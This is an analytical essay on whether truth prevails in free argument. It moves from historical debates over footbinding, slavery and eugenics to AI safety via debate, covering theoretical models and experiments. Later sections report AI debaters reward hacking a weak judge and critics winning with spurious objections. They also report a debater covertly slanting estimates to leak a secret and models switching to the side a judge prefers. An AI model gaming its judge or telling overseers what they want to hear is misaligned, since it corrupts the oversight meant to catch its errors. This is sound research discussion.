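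Honour can keep a practice going after people have stopped believing in it, so the practice's survival doesn't prove that the arguments against it failed to persuade anyone. Suppose all 100 families in a village agree that footbinding is cruel. A mother may still fear that if she leaves her daughter's feet unbound, no respectable family will let its son marry the girl. Each family waits for the others to stop, so the practice continues even though its critics have won the argument. Chinese reformers dealt with this by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet.

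So Appiah's examples count more against the idea that winning an argument is enough to change behaviour than against the contest claim. They also give no reason to think that honour favours justice. Gentlemen fought duels because of honour, and, according to a review from the Carnegie Council, Appiah acknowledges that it has a dark side.

### Is agreement evidence of moral truth?

Even if justice often loses in the short run, it may win over centuries. Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that it does, because societies have moved towards liberalism on one issue after another. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Every country has made slavery illegal, about half of all countries have become democracies since 1800, and torture and wars of conquest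 have lost most of their defenders. Huemer takes this trend as evidence that moral truth exists. Similarly, when scientists in different countries came to agree about the age of the earth, the natural explanation was that they were discovering a fact.

His explanation relies on debate. Some people are slightly better than others at noticing what is wrong with their society's values, though they rarely see the whole truth. Locke, for example, argued for toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Reformers tend to be more rational than defenders of the status quo, so they do better in argument, and they are more likely to be writers or leaders whom others follow. Once society has accepted one reform, the next generation can notice more of what is wrong.

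This would give justice an advantage in argument, but it is doubtful that reformers are reliably on the right side. In the early twentieth century many American scientists, professors and progressive politicians campaigned for eugenics, and more than 30 states passed laws that allowed doctors to sterilise people against their will. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in an opinion that Holmes wrote and Brandeis joined. Huemer could fairly answer that people later rejected these laws, but the example still shows that able and influential reformers can lead a society in the wrong direction for decades.

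A more general objection is that power or interest could have produced the same agreement. Industrialisation, for instance, gave money and influence to people who had no stake in slavery. Huemer replies that this might explain the end of slavery, but that it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had also spread democracy, given women the vote and made torture unacceptable. But the causes could be related. Industrial towns also produced newspapers, schools and large groups of people who wanted political rights, and these could have weakened several old hierarchies at once.

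The countries that abolished slavery also did not decide independently. Britain used its navy and diplomats to make others follow its example. An 80,000 Hours interview reports the historian Christopher Brown's point that many civilisations had slavery, but no lasting movement against it arose before the British one. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown connects the timing of that movement with the American Revolution and its aftermath. If slavery's injustice made abolition inevitable, one would expect more than one society to have begun such a movement. As with Condorcet's jurors, a hundred countries that follow one example are much weaker evidence than a hundred that decide for themselves.

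As a rough illustration, suppose someone gives liberal values a 50% chance of being objectively correct, and thinks agreement on them had an 80% chance of arising if they are. If the agreement had only a 20% chance of arising otherwise, it should raise her confidence to 80%. But if power and interest gave it a 60% chance anyway, her confidence should rise only to about 57%. Huemer's evidence therefore gives the objective correctness of liberal values some support, but how much depends on how likely power and interest were to produce the agreement even if those values are not correct, which is an unsettled historical question.

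### Why free argument may not lead to agreement

The political philosopher John Rawls expected lasting disagreement even among reasonable people. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed the *burdens of judgment*, the reasons people who argue honestly and think clearly may still reach different conclusions. The evidence on a moral question can be complicated and point both ways. People can agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Many moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects how they judge. Both sides may also have values in their favor that cannot all be satisfied.

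Free argument may not settle some moral questions, such as whether to allow assisted dying. One nurse may have watched several patients die in pain after begging for help, while another has seen relatives press an old man to stop being a burden. Even if both know the law, the medical facts and each other's stories, they could discuss the question for years and still vote differently without either being foolish or selfish. Rawls thought that only the oppressive use of state power could make a whole society share one moral or religious outlook. If so, disagreement is a normal result of free argument. But he did not think that every moral question is like this. He treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any theory of justice must fit.

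Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that people can settle a dispute by argument only if they share enough beliefs and ways of deciding what counts as a reason. Opponents in the abortion debate may agree about every biological fact and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person. Each side's arguments assume its own answer to that question, so they give the other side no reason to change its mind. Fogelin called this a *deep disagreement* and thought rational argument could not resolve it, although people might still persuade each other in other ways.

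Deep disagreements are hard to identify in advance. The dispute over slavery might have looked like one in 1780, since many slaveholders thought that God or nature had made some people to serve others. But the two sides shared a religion, an aversion to cruelty and a belief that workers usually deserve wages, so abolitionists had something to argue from. Opponents seldom disagree about everything, and a speaker who cannot attack a principle directly can sometimes show that it has a consequence even its supporters dislike. That doesn't guarantee agreement, because the supporters may accept the consequence, as Fitzhugh did.

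### How the four claims apply to justice

The contest claim is weaker for justice than for fact. A just cause has an advantage if the judges share the convictions it depends on, can hear from the people harmed, and have little to lose. The advantage is much smaller when the judges profit from the injustice. In January 1832, after the enslaved preacher Nat Turner led a revolt, Virginia's House of Delegates openly debated whether to end slavery. The members, many of them slaveholders, voted 73 to 58 against taking action.

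History gives the long-run claim some support. Once people recognize an injustice, they often find it hard to go back to accepting it, and nobody now campaigns to bring back the slave trade. But this record consists of a few large changes that influenced one another, and the effect of argument is hard to separate from the effects of wealth and power. People may never agree on questions like assisted dying.

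The understanding claim should apply at least as well to justice as to fact because, as Mill pointed out, moral questions leave people with objections to answer and theorems don't. A student who reads the case against factory farming and keeps eating meat may still learn which objections he has to answer. But the experiments measured opinions and purchases, so they don't show whether anyone's understanding improved.

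The comparative claim has the strongest case, because the people who benefit from an injustice often have the power to censor its critics. In 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office, and the federal government let southern postmasters withhold such mail. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Southern censors had no reason to suppress arguments for slavery, so their mistakes all favoured the owners. British planters could not silence their critics in this way, and Parliament freed their slaves by law, while ending slavery in the American South took a civil war. Censorship was not the only difference, since the South depended on slavery far more than Britain did.

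## What did AI debate take over from the older claim, and does it hold there?

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, three researchers at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by making them argue with each other. They wanted to address a problem with training by human ratings, which works only as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. Someone who can't do a backflip can still judge a robot's, but nobody can rate a plan or a proof that they don't understand. They suggested that a second system, as capable as the one being judged, could point out flaws that a person would miss.

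### The game

A person asks a question, and two AI systems each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often. After training, users can get an answer without a debate.

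Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI system, Alice, answers Alaska, and another, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate early could have chosen wrongly, because she didn't know about the passport or the express service. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change her mind. It also follows a single line of argument. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has abandoned her original answer.

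The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is a version of the contest claim, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether it is true in a particular setting. If it is, they expect two well-trained systems to try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Computer scientists sort problems by how hard they are to solve and to check. A computer can solve some problems quickly. For others, it may be unable to find a solution quickly but can quickly check one, as a person can check a finished sudoku. Irving and colleagues compare training by human ratings to this kind of checking. They prove that, with perfect players and enough turns, debate lets an equally fast judge settle a much larger class of problems called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with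 a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all, but she can ask Alice how many there are in each half of the range and check that the two counts add up to 78,499. Because the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

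The proof assumes the judge never makes a mistake. A judge who got each of the 20 steps right 95% of the time would get all of them right only about 36% of the time. The proof also assumes Bob always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every such problem.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. With four pixels in total, accuracy was 48.2% with random pixels and 85.2% with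 debate.

The players could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, so the pixels were verifiable evidence of the kind Milgrom and Roberts studied. Random pixels are also a weak baseline, because an honest player who chose all six might have done just as well without an opponent. The honest player's success also depended heavily on the rules, falling to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

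### Resemblances to Aristotle, Milton and Mill

Irving and colleagues compare their game to court cases, competitive debating and the board game Go. They don't derive it from the older defences of free argument, so it is best described as resembling them.

Aristotle knew that a true case could lose because its advocate spoke badly. AI debate largely removes this problem, since both debaters can be copies of one system and therefore about equally skilled. But they are rewarded only for winning and don't have to believe what they argue, whereas Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who really believed them.

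In AI debate, the judge knows less than the debaters, as Aristotle's jurors often knew less than the speakers. But in an ideal debate her job is easier than that of those jurors or Mill's calm bystander, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a point she can settle herself.

Milton mainly wanted the state to stop licensing books, whereas the designers of an AI debate control who speaks, in what order and for how long. This is closer to the Areopagus, which banned irrelevant speeches. Unlike the two sides in a trial, who must oppose each other, both AI debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

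Milton expected truth to win because God was behind it, and Aristotle because the facts usually give the true side better arguments. Irving and colleagues rely instead on lies being harder to defend than to refute, since a liar has to defend every part of his story and his opponent needs to refute only one. Training, like repeated exchanges, could then increase a small advantage for honesty, but it would do the same for lying if lies won more often.

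### A debate about fire doors

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of when the truth wins. Two debaters know every fact about the world and take turns revealing one fact at a time. They can choose which facts to reveal but can't lie about them. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on each fact and stops listening after a fixed number of turns. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.

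Suppose the question is whether all ten fire doors in a building are closed. They are, but the judge thinks each door is as likely to be open as closed, so she starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024 that all ten are closed. Each debater may reveal five facts. The honest one shows her five closed doors, which raises the probability to 1 in 32. The dishonest one claims that some door is open and reveals five facts about the windows. The judge ends up about 97% sure that at least one door is open, so the false answer wins.

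With ten turns, the honest debater could have shown the judge every door. Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth always wins if each debater has at least as many turns as relevant facts. If they have even one turn too few, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible.

The dishonest debater wins partly because the judge treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. A sceptical judge, like the one in the land valuation, would take the dishonest debater's silence about open doors as a sign that there were none. The honest debater could also challenge him to name an open door, which the judge could then check. The model doesn't include general claims and challenges like this, and Kovařík and Carey think they are probably critical to debate's success.

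Other questions are hard even for a careful judge. Someone who has seen nine of ten doors still can't tell whether the number of closed doors is even. A debater can also stall by raising one unlikely problem after another, each of which takes the opponent a turn to answer, until time runs out.

Short debates can also go wrong when the judge has to add up many pieces of evidence. Suppose 20 pieces worth one point each support the true answer, and three pieces worth five points each support the false one. The true answer leads 20 to 15. But if each side can present only three pieces, the judge hears three points for the true answer and 15 for the false one.

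### Flaws that nobody can find

The debaters in this model know everything relevant, which real debaters won't. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 100 steps for a conclusion that Bob has good reason to doubt. One step is wrong, but neither of them can find it. If Bob has to guess which one, he will be right one time in 100. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument. Irving and colleagues had imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, but in their example one system could name its first false statement.

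Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. If the estimator gives each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong.

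According to Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, this method ensures that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, under certain stability assumptions. The example shows why these assumptions are needed. If Bob gave each step a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 90% chance, and few judges could tell an estimate of 99% from one of 99.9%. Roughly, the guarantee covers arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences.

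Holland and colleagues also describe a problem that remains even when the judge reaches the right verdict. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests its maintenance was neglected. The judge is right about the bridge, but she has also learned something that nobody was debating and that the debater may have wanted her to think about.

They prove this for a form of debate about a long calculation. One system estimates the probability of each step's result, and an opponent can challenge any estimate that seems wrong. The judge must tolerate small errors, because honest estimates vary too. A debater who knows a secret yes-or-no fact can therefore push every estimate slightly up for yes or slightly down for no. If the push is small enough, the debater wins about as often as before. But the information the debate reveals about the secret grows at least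 in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the push, up to a limit. By this measure, 100 pushes of one tenth the size can reveal as much as one full-sized push.

The result assumes that small errors don't change the calculation's outcome too much, that each step has between a 1% and a 99% chance of going either way, and that the judge is uncertain about the secret. It also assumes an honest opponent who checks one estimate at a time. If the opponent can also challenge a persistent slant over many steps, a debater who pushes hard enough to trigger this check wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. The theorem is about information rather than belief, so it doesn't show that a human judge would notice the slant or draw the intended conclusion.

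### Experiments with an answer key

Researchers usually compare debate with a judge who answers alone, or with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Early results depended heavily on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2023 Julian Michael and others found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when people debated questions about a text the judge couldn't read. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same approach did not work with GPT-4 as the debater. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others had more success with AI debaters, and found that making them more persuasive made judges more accurate.

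In 2024, another team, led by Zachary Kenton, tested debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Judges who watched a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding the relevant passages in text hidden from the judge. Finding those passages is useful, but it doesn't show that debate helps a judge recognise a bad argument.

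*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden text. The study recruited 507 people for several versions of an experiment about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main version, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

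This is some of the best evidence that debate helps people, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so anything that made people guess again would have moved them towards 50%. Only the last 7.6 points of the gain were better than guessing. Combining several people's answers helped, as Condorcet would have predicted. When votes were counted by group, with more weight given to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

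AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. The researchers also formed panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some copies to start from a false belief. Copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. Judges who share weaknesses, like voters who share a prejudice, are poor at correcting one another.

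Style can sway human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. When one side used slanted rhetoric, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. This effect doesn't in itself favour lies, but a system whose only goal is to win has a reason to learn such rhetoric, which can then defeat a better argument.

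Elasky and colleagues examined where the benefit comes from. One AI system solved programming or logic problems and defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they heard the critic as well as the defence. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and judges improved mainly at rejecting wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

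A single independent criticism gave the judges almost all the help they got, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, in which the truth is supposed to emerge through claim and counterclaim. The help these judges got was closer to a good second reader's comments than to Milton's combat between truth and falsehood.

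### Training systems to win

None of these experiments from 2026 trained the debaters, although the 2018 proposal is a method of training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train debaters, on hard maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and rewarded those it judged correct. The solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

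The researchers then added a critic, which gained whatever the solver lost. The judge remained much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the solver kept its accuracy as training continued. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a solver trained with the actual answers. Keeping the accuracy matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

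However, this worked only with a limit on the critic's words. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. The solver already solved well over half the problems correctly, so the critic must often have won by attacking correct solutions, which means that lying was easier than refuting a lie under those rules. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem but kept the critic from explaining some objections properly. Another team, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, found that training improved the solver's accuracy while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

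### Arguing against one's own belief

Most experiments with an answer key assign one debater the false answer and call that debater the liar. But lying usually means saying something you believe is false. A system that wrongly believes a bridge is safe, and argues that it is, is mistaken but not lying. It might defend its mistake as sincerely, and perhaps as skillfully, as its opponent defends the truth. If the same system has to argue that the bridge is unsafe, it defends the true answer while arguing against its own belief.

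Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to isolate the effect of belief. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as a choice between breaking a promise and breaking the law. They asked each of four AI models every question five times and counted its most common answer as its belief. They reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

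In one set of debates, four models each argued both sides of every question. All four won more often when they defended the view they had given beforehand. The researchers take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Debaters may also win more often when arguing for what they believe because the judge shares their opinions. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever side each of them took, which suggests that it often voted for its own opinion. AI models may share many opinions because they learn from similar material. Suppose the judge ignores the arguments and always votes for its own opinion, which matches a debater's on 80 questions out of 100. The debater will win 80% of the time when it argues for what it believes and 20% when it argues against it. Having each model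 argue both sides corrects for differences in skill between the models, but not for opinions they share with the judge. A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree, and compare how well a believer and an unbeliever defend the same side before the same judge.

The researchers also asked a different model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own view. It rated the arguments *against* the debater's view higher on clarity, relevance and amount of evidence. This fits better with the idea that the insincere side lost because the judge disagreed with it than with the idea that models argue badly when they are insincere, although GPT-5-chat may have had biases of its own.

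Speaking order also mattered. When one model could answer the other within each round, the second speaker won much more often than chance in nearly every pairing. Kovařík and Carey had proposed treating such an effect as a warning sign, because a debate whose result depends heavily on who speaks last is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

Without an answer key, a study like this can measure whether debate rewards a system for arguing for the answer it gives elsewhere. That is one part of honesty, and it matters because a system that argues against its own view may be hiding something from the judge. But the study can't show that the winning answers are right. Sincere arguments could win every time and still support a mistake that every model had learned from the same sources. The measure of belief is also rough, as Carro and colleagues admit, since a model may repeat an answer because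 its developers trained it to.

Before some of the debates, the researchers let a model choose which side to defend and told it about the judge's personality, which they had designed to clash with the model's own view. Models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely did so when they knew nothing about the judge. This is a problem for a method that rewards winning. Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer so that neither would have to lie. But if both expect the judge to prefer a falsehood, they may both choose it, and neither will refute it.
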